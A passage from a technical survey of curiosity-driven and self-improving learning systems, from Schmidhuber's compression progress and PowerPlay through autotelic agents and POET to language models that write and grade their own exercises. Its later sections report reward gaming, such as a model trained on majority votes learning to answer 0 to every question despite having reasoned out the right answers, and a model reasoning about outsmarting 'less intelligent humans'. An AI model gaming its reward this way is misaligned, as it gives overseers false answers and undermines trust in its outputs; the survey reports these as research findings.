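$$r = C(\text{old}, h) - C(\text{new}, h).$$

Here $C$ is the length of the shortest description of the agent's history that the model has found, including the model itself. Memorising past coin tosses therefore brings no reward, because storing the list takes as many bits as it saves. An agent that sits in the dark can soon compress its history to almost nothing, while one that watches white noise can't compress its history at all. Neither can make further progress, so both situations are boring in Schmidhuber's sense.

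What counts as noise depends on the learner. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but a model that only counts which digits tend to follow which will do no better than guessing, so to that model the digits are as random as coin flips. Whoever chooses the compressor and its learning algorithm therefore also decides what the agent can find interesting. Re-testing the compressor on the whole history is also slow, and the reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it. Schmidhuber left open when a system could measure progress both accurately and with little computation. He assumed that a better explanation of the past is worth having, and set aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm.

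The evidence from 1991 is encouraging but limited. An agent moved among 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some randomly. When rewarded for progress, the agent reduced the model's error on the predictable reactions up to ten times faster than random exploration did. The experiment did not measure how much better progress is than raw error as a reward.

In 1997 Schmidhuber tried a different defence against noise. Two programs proposed experiments to each other and bet on the outcomes, with the winner taking the loser's stake. Neither side could expect to gain by betting on a fair coin, so a program could win consistently only by exploiting a regularity that its opponent had not yet learned.

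*BAMDP Shaping* stopped its agent from watching the TV by splitting the bonus into two parts. The first part rewards the agent for moving between states and subtracts that reward if it moves back, so going in circles adds nothing. The second part grows as the agent gathers experience, up to a limit. With this bonus, the agent still explored and also collected the real reward.

### Why the true objective can be the wrong reward

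All these rewards came from a person's idea of what curiosity is. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked instead which reward would be best for a given learner. A fitness function $F$ scores the learner's whole life, and the optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over a set of environments $E$:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(\text{life of the learner trained on } r \text{ in } E)\big].$$

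This is the same two-loop arrangement, with the reward function $r$ in place of $\eta$ and fitness $F$ as the meta-objective. The best $r$ need not be $F$ itself, even though $F$ measures what the agent should achieve.

Singh and colleagues found a different answer in a small simulation. An agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with barriers, food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

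The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and only −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness, as did every other reward function that beat the best fitness-based one. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty. It peaked at a difference of 0.04, and when the penalty was too large the agent stayed near the water. The agent's algorithm, Q-learning, would eventually find the best policy for a reward based on eating alone, but the agent lived for only 75,000 steps. With the thirst penalty, it learned sooner to drink, which was a step towards getting food.

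Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a limited agent may serve its designer's objective better when trained on a different reward. An agent trained on reward $r$ ends up with some behaviour $b(r)$, and the designer wants the behaviour with the highest fitness $F$. Training on $F$ itself yields $b(F)$, but the agent's limits may make this behaviour less fit than one learned from another reward. Only an unlimited agent is certain to learn the behaviour that maximises $F$ when trained on $F$, and for that agent no other reward can do better.

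In one set of experiments, researchers varied how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan as it looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. If the worm was too far away for the bird's plans to reach, every action looked equally worthless and the bird wandered at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current position, and searched for the best weights. The bonus made no difference to a bird that did no planning, or to one that planned eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. For birds in between, it helped greatly, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

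The effect was more extreme when the bird could not see the worm until it stood on it. These are the average numbers of worms eaten per step:

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Trained on worms alone | 0.0000086 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

Training on the designer's own goal produced a bird that ate about 1/700 as much as one acting at random. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the recency bonus a weight of 0.989. With this reward, the bird, which lacked memory, reached about two thirds of the performance of the agent with memory.

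### Learning the reward itself

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying thousands of candidates, which is impractical when the reward is a neural network. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) uses meta-gradients instead. The policy learns from the real reward plus a learned one, while the meta-gradients adjust the learned reward to increase only the real reward the policy earns.

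Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went further and trained the policy on the learned reward only. Their reward function $r_\eta$ is a recurrent network that takes in the agent's whole history $\tau$, including real rewards from earlier episodes. The two loops are

$$\text{inner: } \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{episode}} \bar\gamma^{\,t}\, r_\eta(\tau_{t+1})\Big], \qquad \text{outer: } \max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{lifetime}} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1}\Big],$$

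where $r_{t+1}$ is the real reward and a lifetime spans many episodes. Each lifetime starts with a random policy, so knowledge can pass from one lifetime to the next only through $r_\eta$.

In one experiment, the agent can collect three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the environment draws their values at random and then keeps them fixed: A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. C is the safe choice, worth 0.25 on average, while A is worth zero on average. But an agent that tries both and then sticks with the better one can expect about 0.40 per episode from then on, so trying A is a good idea over a lifetime even though it is a bad one for a single episode.

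The learned reward drew new agents to A and C in the first episodes and then to whichever had turned out better, and it penalised going to B. The agents' behaviour came close to a near-optimal strategy that the researchers had designed by hand. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the lifetime objective with the return of a single episode. In a variant where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which made the policy more random just when the agent needed to change it.

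The system developed curiosity without explicit instruction and stayed curious only while this helped it earn reward in these tasks. By contrast, agents given a standard novelty bonus kept exploring an empty room after they had found the only goal.

Transferring a policy is more efficient than transferring a reward when both the agent and the world are familiar. RL², a recurrent network that serves as the learned policy, did better than the learned reward because it already encoded how to move around. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, so that left meant right and up meant down, RL² did poorly. The learned reward still worked because it scores the states an agent reaches, not the actions that led there. It also helped agents with extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with neither. All these experiments used small grid worlds,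 with real rewards and a distribution of tasks that the researchers had written.

### PowerPlay

An agent that invents its own tasks needs a rule for which ones to accept, and some protection against forgetting. Schmidhuber proposed PowerPlay in *POWERPLAY* (2011) and gave a fuller account of it in a journal article, *PowerPlay* (Schmidhuber, 2013). The system keeps a problem solver $s$ and a growing list of tasks that the solver can do. A task consists of a problem and a procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded. Round $i$ runs as follows:

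1. A search procedure picks a candidate program and gives it limited time.
2. The candidate writes down a task $T$ and a modified solver $q$.
3. It must then demonstrate that the old solver $s_{i-1}$ fails on $T$, and that $q$ solves $T$ along with every earlier task $T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}$.
4. If it succeeds, $T$ joins the list, $q$ becomes the new solver $s_i$, and the next round begins. Otherwise the search tries another candidate.

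The task may also be to do something old with less time or memory.

The search first tries candidates that are short and quick to check, so the winner tends to be both. In one version, a candidate that is $L$ bits long may run for $2^{m-L}$ steps in phase $m$. In phase 12, a 5-bit candidate gets 128 steps and an 11-bit candidate gets 2. If no candidate succeeds, the next phase doubles each candidate's time limit. Searching for a task and a solver together is easier than searching for a solver alone, because the system can always pick a problem just beyond its present ability.

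Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, tested PowerPlay on two small problems. In the simpler one, a network labels each point of a square as 0 or 1. The system invents a task by picking a point and requiring the network to give the opposite of its current label. It can also try to simplify the network by shrinking its weights. The boundary between the two labels started close to a straight line and became more curved as tasks accumulated.

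In the other experiment, a recurrent network moved a small window over a photograph of Lugano. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it added 340 tasks to its list. Only 67 were new skills, and the other 273 simplified the network. To learn a skill, the network had to halt after some sequence of movements when given a new input code, and still be able to reproduce the final states of all its earlier skills. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task, but learning a new skill changed only 2.9 on average.

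If each new solver must repeat every task on the list, $n$ rounds need at least $n(n+1)/2$ tests, which is 2,278 for 67 skills and about half a million for 1,000. Testing candidates that fail adds more. The system can save work by recording which tasks use which connection and repeating only the tasks that a change could affect. Srivastava and colleagues say that this, together with the small number of changes, avoids a slowdown proportional to the number of tasks.

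The saving depends on which connections change, however. If each task uses 600 of the network's 1,120 connections, changing three at random would affect about 90% of the tasks. PowerPlay benefits only if its successful changes affect rarely used connections. The search favours such changes because they are faster to check, and the network gradually came to use different connections for different tasks.

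Schmidhuber describes other ways to limit the work of re-checking old tasks. The system can freeze everything that earlier tasks use and only add new parts, which makes forgetting impossible but enlarges the solver. It can look for a proof that the solver can still do the old tasks. Or it can accept some losses, as long as average performance does not fall. In a world that changes by itself, even a full re-check does not show that the solver's old actions would still succeed, because the system only replays the recorded observations and verifies that the solver responds with the same actions.

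The user of PowerPlay defines the possible tasks, solvers and candidate programs. In theory the tasks can include everything computable, but in these experiments they were labelled points and input codes. The measure of interest is also fixed. The system takes whichever valid task it can find, solve and check soonest, whether the skill is useful or arbitrary. In the labelling experiment, the tasks only contradicted the network's current answers and contained no regularity to discover. Srivastava and colleagues hoped that such play would later speed up learning on tasks set by people, but they did not test this. Schmidhuber concedes that earlier play would not help with some outside tasks and could even slow the search on some.

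### Agents that choose their own goals

Developmental robotics, which draws on how children learn, has a less demanding way of letting agents set tasks. Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it generates its own goals and learning signals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), their survey of the field, distinguishes these agents from those that learn to pursue many goals set by someone else.

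An autotelic agent has three parts: a distribution it draws goals from, a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ that takes the goal $g$ as an extra input, and a reward function that measures success at $g$. In each episode, the agent draws a goal, acts, scores itself and updates its policy. It may also update the goal distribution. It does not need to re-check every earlier skill, but it can forget them.

Learning progress is a natural way to choose among goals. In CURIOUS, which Colas and colleagues published in 2019, a simulated robot arm tracks its success rate at several kinds of goal and practises mostly those where the rate is changing. A goal with a success rate stuck at 0% or 95% gets little attention, while one whose rate has risen from 30% to 50% gets a lot. The system uses the absolute size of the change, so a goal whose rate has fallen from 90% to 70% gets just as much, which counteracts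 forgetting. Some goals involve cubes that the arm cannot reach, and it mostly leaves these alone because its success rate does not improve with practice.

Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe how an agent's choice of goals produces a curriculum, in which skills learned on easy goals help it reach harder ones. They stress that this depends on how the agent represents goals. An agent whose goals are positions of its hand will never choose stacking two blocks as a goal. People usually define the representation, but in 2018 Ashvin Nair and colleagues had a robot learn one. A network compressed camera images into short codes, and the robot picked codes as goals and tried to reach scenes with similar codes. People still chose the camera, the network and the measure of similarity.

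When two agents share a world and choose their own goals, goals that need both of them are harder to pursue. If each agent picks one of ten goals at random, they will agree only a tenth of the time. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) lets the agents exchange messages so they can learn to coordinate their choices.

### Environments that evolve with the agents

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published in 2019, invents whole environments. Each is a two-dimensional obstacle course with gaps, stumps and rough ground, paired with a simulated two-legged walker that POET trains on it. From time to time, POET makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers that describe existing ones, such as the width of the gaps. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker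 if another does better there.

POET runs existing walkers on each new course and discards the course as too hard or too easy if they score too low or too high. Among the remaining courses, it prefers those least like any it has made before. Wang and colleagues found that POET's walkers could cross courses that walkers trained on them from scratch could not. A direct curriculum, which gradually made the starting course more like the hard one, also failed on the hardest courses. POET's walkers often reached a solution after training on a quite different course, which nobody would have thought to include in the curriculum.

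The difficulty rule is simpler than learning progress but more likely to accept tasks that teach nothing. A game of guessing coin tosses gives every player a score of about one half, so the rule would never reject it as too easy or too hard. POET avoids this problem because its designers built courses where skill matters. They also chose the kinds of obstacle, the scoring and both difficulty bounds. POET can vary only a handful of numbers, so it eventually runs out of new courses. Enhanced POET, from 2020, uses small neural networks to generate the terrain. It also judges a course by how existing walkers rank on it, instead of using a hand-written measure of how much two courses differ.

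### Language models as judges of what is interesting

An agent rewarded for learning progress can keep practising trivial tasks, even if its progress is measured perfectly. Once it can collect one piece of wood, for example, it can make real progress at collecting two, then three, and so on indefinitely. *OMNI* (2023) identifies this as a central difficulty for open-ended learning, the study of systems that never run out of new things to learn, because researchers can measure whether a task is learnable but have no formula for whether it is worth learning. It proposes asking a language model which tasks are worth learning, since such models are trained on a great deal of human writing about what people find interesting.

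OMNI chooses tasks by both learning progress and interestingness. It estimates the agent's learning progress on each task, and it uses a language model, prompted with the tasks the agent already does well, to predict which of the others would be interesting next. The agent practices tasks labeled boring much less. In OMNI's tests, which included a version of the survival game Crafter with repetitive tasks added, agents learned more this way than when tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

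OMNI picks tasks from a list, while its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses language models to write new tasks and the code for their environments. The model that proposes tasks can take in only a few earlier ones at a time, so it may repeat another task in the archive. The system therefore retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the new one and has a model judge whether the new task is still interesting compared with them. This check relies on models being better at judging ideas than at producing them. The procedure copies how researchers draw on a few papers for an idea and then search the literature to find out whether it is new.

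The possible tasks now include almost anything that a program can express in the simulator, a far wider range than POET's obstacle courses. However, a model trained on human text rates how interesting each task is, guided by a prompt that mentions qualities such as novelty, surprise and worth. The learning agent's experience does not change that model. The system will discard a task that would teach the agent something valuable if the model rates it as uninteresting.

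SENSEI, a 2025 method by Cansu Sancaktar, Christian Gumbsch and colleagues, has a vision-language model pick the more interesting image from pairs taken in an environment, then trains a reward function on those choices. The agent receives this reward plus a bonus for situations in which the predictions of several world models differ. The bonus also addresses the coin problem, because well-trained models all give heads a probability of one half, so their predictions agree even though they can't predict individual flips.

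MAGELLAN, by Loris Gaven and colleagues, also uses learning progress, but can handle very large sets of goals. CURIOUS had to practise each kind of goal repeatedly to learn how its success rate was changing, which is impractical with thousands of them. MAGELLAN's agent is a language model that learns to predict its own success rate from the wording of a goal, so progress on one goal raises its estimate for similar goals it has never tried. In a simulated world where many goals were impossible, MAGELLAN was the only method compared that enabled the agent to master all the achievable ones, even as the researchers replaced the set of goals during training.

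## Language models that write and grade their own exercises

OMNI-EPIC uses language models to write tasks for a separate learning agent. A language model can also write exercises for itself and learn by solving them. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models in a loop in which a proposer writes a problem, a solver tries it several times, and a verifier checks whether the answers are right. Reinforcement learning trains the solver to give answers that the verifier accepts and the proposer to write problems of a useful difficulty. The proposer and solver can be one model or two copies of it. The verifier can be an external program or the model itself, and this choice largely determines what the model can learn.

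### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, made the exercises out of Python programs, because running a program settles what it outputs. Each exercise starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest. Given the list [3, 9, 4], it returns 6. There are three kinds of exercise:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 6.
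- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives 6 counts, so [0, 6] is as good as the original list.
- **Induction.** The solver sees half of a set of input–output pairs, with a short description, and writes a program. The hidden pairs then test it, so a program that only memorises the visible ones fails.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The system discards programs that crash, use certain sensitive packages or give different outputs on two runs. On its own, the two-run check would pass half of all programs that return a fair coin toss. The proposer's prompt also includes a few earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues supplied only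 one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver's reward for a right answer is 1. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the solver's success rate over $n$ attempts at the problem:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two successes in eight attempts earn the proposer 0.75, and a single success earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty pay the most, although by this formula the highest payment goes to the lowest success rate above zero. The two statements are easier to reconcile once chance comes in. The proposer controls how hard a problem is, but not how many attempts happen to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected reward is

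$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n,$$

where the second term removes the payment for problems that defeat the solver every time. With eight attempts, this peaks at a success probability of about 0.26. With 64 attempts it peaks at about 0.06, so giving the solver more attempts makes harder problems more profitable.

One model plays both roles in all three kinds of exercise. That makes six jobs, and a reward that is typical for one may be unusually high for another. The training algorithm therefore compares each reward with the average for the same job.

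The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One is a general model and the other, Coder, had extra training on code. The table gives average scores on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, along with the best competitor built from each version.

| Starting model and training | Problems collected by people | Code | Math | Average |
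|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no further training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder, no further training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coder, AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The best Absolute Zero model, which started from Coder, beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues report its score as a record for models of this size. But when Absolute Zero started from the general model, it finished 1.8 points *below* Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the record depends partly on the choice of starting model. The improvement in mathematics is still striking, because the exercises contained only code.

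Training the proposer accounts for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained, since the general model still reached 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained. Removing the induction exercises lowered the score by 3 points, as did hiding the earlier exercises from the proposer.

Among the Coder models, the gain grew from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on mathematics problems that people had collected. It also occasionally wrote alarming passages while reasoning, including one about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

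The "zero" in the name refers to the exercises. The starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and people chose Python, the kinds of exercise and both rewards.

### R-Zero

Most mathematics questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the program with a vote. They start with two copies of a model, the Challenger and the Solver. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's questions ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match this key, the Challenger's reward is

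$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty if the question's wording resembles others in the same batch. The reward peaks at 1 when half the answers match. At a share of one quarter it is 0.5, where Absolute Zero would pay 0.75.

More importantly, $\hat p$ measures agreement, while $\bar r$ in Absolute Zero measures correctness. A question about how a fair coin landed would therefore earn close to the full reward, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning reward from coin tosses.

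The case for aiming at one half comes from how the Solver learns. Both copies train with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer by subtracting the average reward for all answers to the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, and Huang and colleagues cite theory that links it to how much the Solver can still learn. However, their reward falls faster than the variance as $p$ moves away from one half. At $p = \tfrac14$, the variance is three quarters of its maximum, while the reward is half of its maximum.

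In each round of R-Zero, the Challenger trains for five steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and the Solver trains on them for fifteen steps. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 in the main results, though the abstract gives the gain as 6.5 points. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero reached 46.4, and R-Zero with an untrained Challenger reached 45.0. On the eight-billion-parameter model, R-Zero led Absolute Zero by only about one point. Two models derived from Llama gained between two and three points.

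*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) ran the released R-Zero code on the same 4B model, with a slightly different set of benchmarks. The overall score rose from 56.8 to 65.6 in the first round, then stayed level at 66.2 and 65.8. Much of the gain came from grade-school word problems, where accuracy rose from 74% to 91%. Accuracy fell from 8.1% to 4.2% on the 2025 AIME, a hard competition for high-school students.

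Huang and colleagues also kept training beyond the third round and found that the gains do not last. These are the mathematics scores for three sizes of model:

| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

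Every model stayed well above its starting score, and the larger ones kept their gains longer. All three are small, so the table is weak evidence of when a much larger model would peak.

One possible cause is errors in the answer key. As the questions got harder, the vote became less reliable. In the 4B model's first round, 71% of the keys were right according to Google's Gemini, but by the fourth only 42% were. Wrong keys do not explain everything, however, because in the third round the 1.7B model lost two points with 52% of its keys right, while the 4B model improved with 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce the variety of a model's answers and amplify its biases.

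A single model playing both roles did worse. Its score peaked after one round, and by round three only a third of its answer keys were correct. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python computes the answers, so a bias shared by the proposer and solver cannot make the answer key wrong.

### SEAL

In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, people decide how an exercise changes the solver's weights. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), leaves part of this decision to the model. Given a new passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", for example a list of statements that follow from the passage. After fine-tuning on the self-edit, which changes its weights, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. Its accuracy is the reward for the self-edit. SEAL tries several self-edits for each passage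 and trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

This method again has two loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model, and in the outer loop the model learns to write the fine-tuning data. The meta-objective comes from outside the model, because people wrote the questions and answers.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised accuracy only to 33.5%, while fine-tuning on the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of training to write better notes, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than the 46.3% achieved with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

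In another experiment, a small Llama model also chose training settings, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and ways to vary the examples. The tasks were coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark, selected because a good configuration could solve them. The model's self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before reward training and 72.5% after. A configuration designed by people solved all the puzzles.

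When SEAL's model absorbed one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined. The reward depends only on the current passage, so it doesn't penalize a self-edit that damages older knowledge. PowerPlay avoids this by re-testing old skills, but that would take a lot of computation here, since scoring a single self-edit already requires a fine-tuning run and takes 30 to 45 seconds.

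### Models that grade themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University, was an early attempt to do without an outside grader. Their model, Llama 2 70B, wrote several responses to each request and graded each out of five using written criteria. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-graded response over its lowest-graded one. Over three versions of the model, the share of responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. This measures how much a judge likes the responses, and a persuasive wrong answer can score well.

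When questions have definite answers, a model can grade its own answers more simply, by majority vote. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in 2025, has a model answer each test question many times without seeing the correct answer, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches the majority. It more than doubled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME.

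Other methods use the model's confidence as the reward. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time giving a probability to every possible next token. If it spreads its probability evenly it has no idea what comes next, and if nearly all the probability is on one token it is almost certain. One reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another rewards low entropy, where the entropy is

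$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when the model is completely certain. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is right.

A model's score can rise after such training even if the reward taught it nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random, and its score on a standard set of math problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Llama models did not benefit in the same way. Qwen probably improved because training brought out habits it already had, such as reasoning in code. Absolute Zero and R-Zero also had their largest gains on Qwen models, so part of those gains may have the same cause.

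### When self-grading adds something

A model can learn from its own grading only if it grades better than it answers. Yuda Song and colleagues made this precise in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Let $f$ be the distribution of the model's answers, and let $u(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is right and 0 otherwise. Let $f_g$ be the distribution left after the model has used its own grades to select among those answers. The generation–verification gap is

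$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_g}[u(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u(y)],$$

or how much accuracy the model gains by selecting.

A model can select which of its own answers to train on by majority vote. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent attempts is right 73% of the time, a gap of 13 points over a single attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time and the gap is −13 points, so training on the vote makes the model worse. With more possible answers, a vote can succeed even when most attempts fail. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong answers come up 10% of the time each, the most common answer in a large enough sample will almost always be the right one.

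Training on the vote also closes the gap in accuracy between the vote and a single attempt. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right and comes up 60% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the right one comes up 30% of the time. A single attempt is right 48% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, the same as the vote, and the gap is zero. The model also stops giving the right answers it sometimes gave on the 40 difficult questions.

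Real training can do better than this if practice on some questions changes the most common answer on others. But Song and colleagues found that the gap nearly disappeared within a few rounds of self-improvement. They found hardly any gap on questions of fact, where a model that does not know the answer cannot recognise it either.

### How the gains turn into collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting in a long reinforcement learning run. They expected it to help as long as the gap stayed positive. At first the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers. Later its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same final answer to every question.

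*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the most probable answer drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is right. In the example with 100 questions, this would cause only the plateau. But a model can get the maximum reward even more simply by answering 0 to every question, because its answers then always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B did this after 846 training steps on science questions. On one question about the amount of sucrose in a solution and another about the top speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning contained the right answers, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both and received a reward of 1 each time. Through training, the model had learned not to give answers it could still work out.

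GRPO makes such a collapse hard to reverse. When all the answers to a question agree, they receive the same reward, so every score in the group is zero and nothing pushes the model back towards the right answer.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found the same problem when it trained three Qwen models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, on a standard mathematics dataset. The accuracy of the majority vote fell sharply in all of them. It stayed stable when the paper rephrased each question and used the vote on one version as the answer key for the other. This method makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that answered 0 to both versions would, in principle, still receive the full reward.

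Confidence rewards have the same weakness, because a model can raise its confidence without becoming more accurate. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

### Attempts to prolong the gains

Much of the work in 2026 tries to improve R-Zero's questions. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so a Challenger can avoid it by rephrasing the same question. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) tries to make questions more varied by randomly blocking some of the tokens the proposer could use. Invalid questions can also survive R-Zero's filter, because it only checks how much the answers agree. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) looks for these questions and compares a solver trained on the original set with one trained on repaired versions.

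*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) uses several variants of the Solver and gives the Challenger an extra reward when the variants' most common answers differ. This can reveal a question that one variant gets confidently wrong. But the coin question would also get the extra reward, because chance would decide each variant's most common answer. The answer key is still decided by a vote, now over all the variants' answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a Judge that scores the answers.

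More voters or judges help only if they make different mistakes. Variants of one model have had largely the same training, so they may share a false belief, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. An outside check can catch an error they all make. In Absolute Zero, for example, Python rejects a wrong predicted output however many attempts agree on it.

A search system can provide an outside check in place of a program that computes the answer. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer to write questions that take several steps to answer, and a solver to answer them by searching for information. Both models rely on an outside search system. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, so it moves on to harder ones. People don't write the questions or the answers, but the search returns documents containing information the models may not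 have.

Every outside check also covers only part of what matters. Python can confirm that a program returns 6, but not that the exercise was worth doing. Absolute Zero places no conditions on the descriptions that accompany its induction exercises. Creative writing and dialogue often have no single right answer to check. Huang and colleagues list these among the tasks that R-Zero cannot yet handle, since a vote on the best ending for a story would only measure which ending the model writes most often.

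## Early programs and networks that changed their own learning rule

Even SEAL, which lets a model choose some of its own training settings, relies on a learning algorithm that people wrote. Decades earlier, researchers had tried to let programs change their own learning algorithms as well, but the computers of the time could run only tiny versions of the systems they envisioned.

### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. AM stored each concept as code in the programming language LISP and made new concepts by editing the code. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined which edits it tried and which results it pursued. Its early discoveries attracted attention, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed, as Haase (1987) put it in *Discovery Systems*. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and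 Brown blame AM's limits on its heuristics, because AM opened up new fields but could not find new heuristics suited to them.

The obvious remedy, letting the program discover heuristics in the same way as concepts, failed at first. Lenat (1983) explains why in *EURISKO*. LISP is so close to mathematics that a blind edit to the code for a mathematical concept often gives another sensible concept, but the same kind of edit to a heuristic almost always gave a useless rule. Lenat therefore split each heuristic in EURISKO, AM's successor, into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and its actions. Changing one part then usually produced a meaningful variant. The program's ability to edit its own rules was of little use until a person had found a notation in which small edits made sense.

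EURISKO worked in eight fields, including number theory and chip design. One was finding heuristics that help to find heuristics, and another was finding new kinds of parts for describing concepts. Lenat also wrote the control code, which decides what to work on next, in the same editable form so that the program could improve it too. He reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

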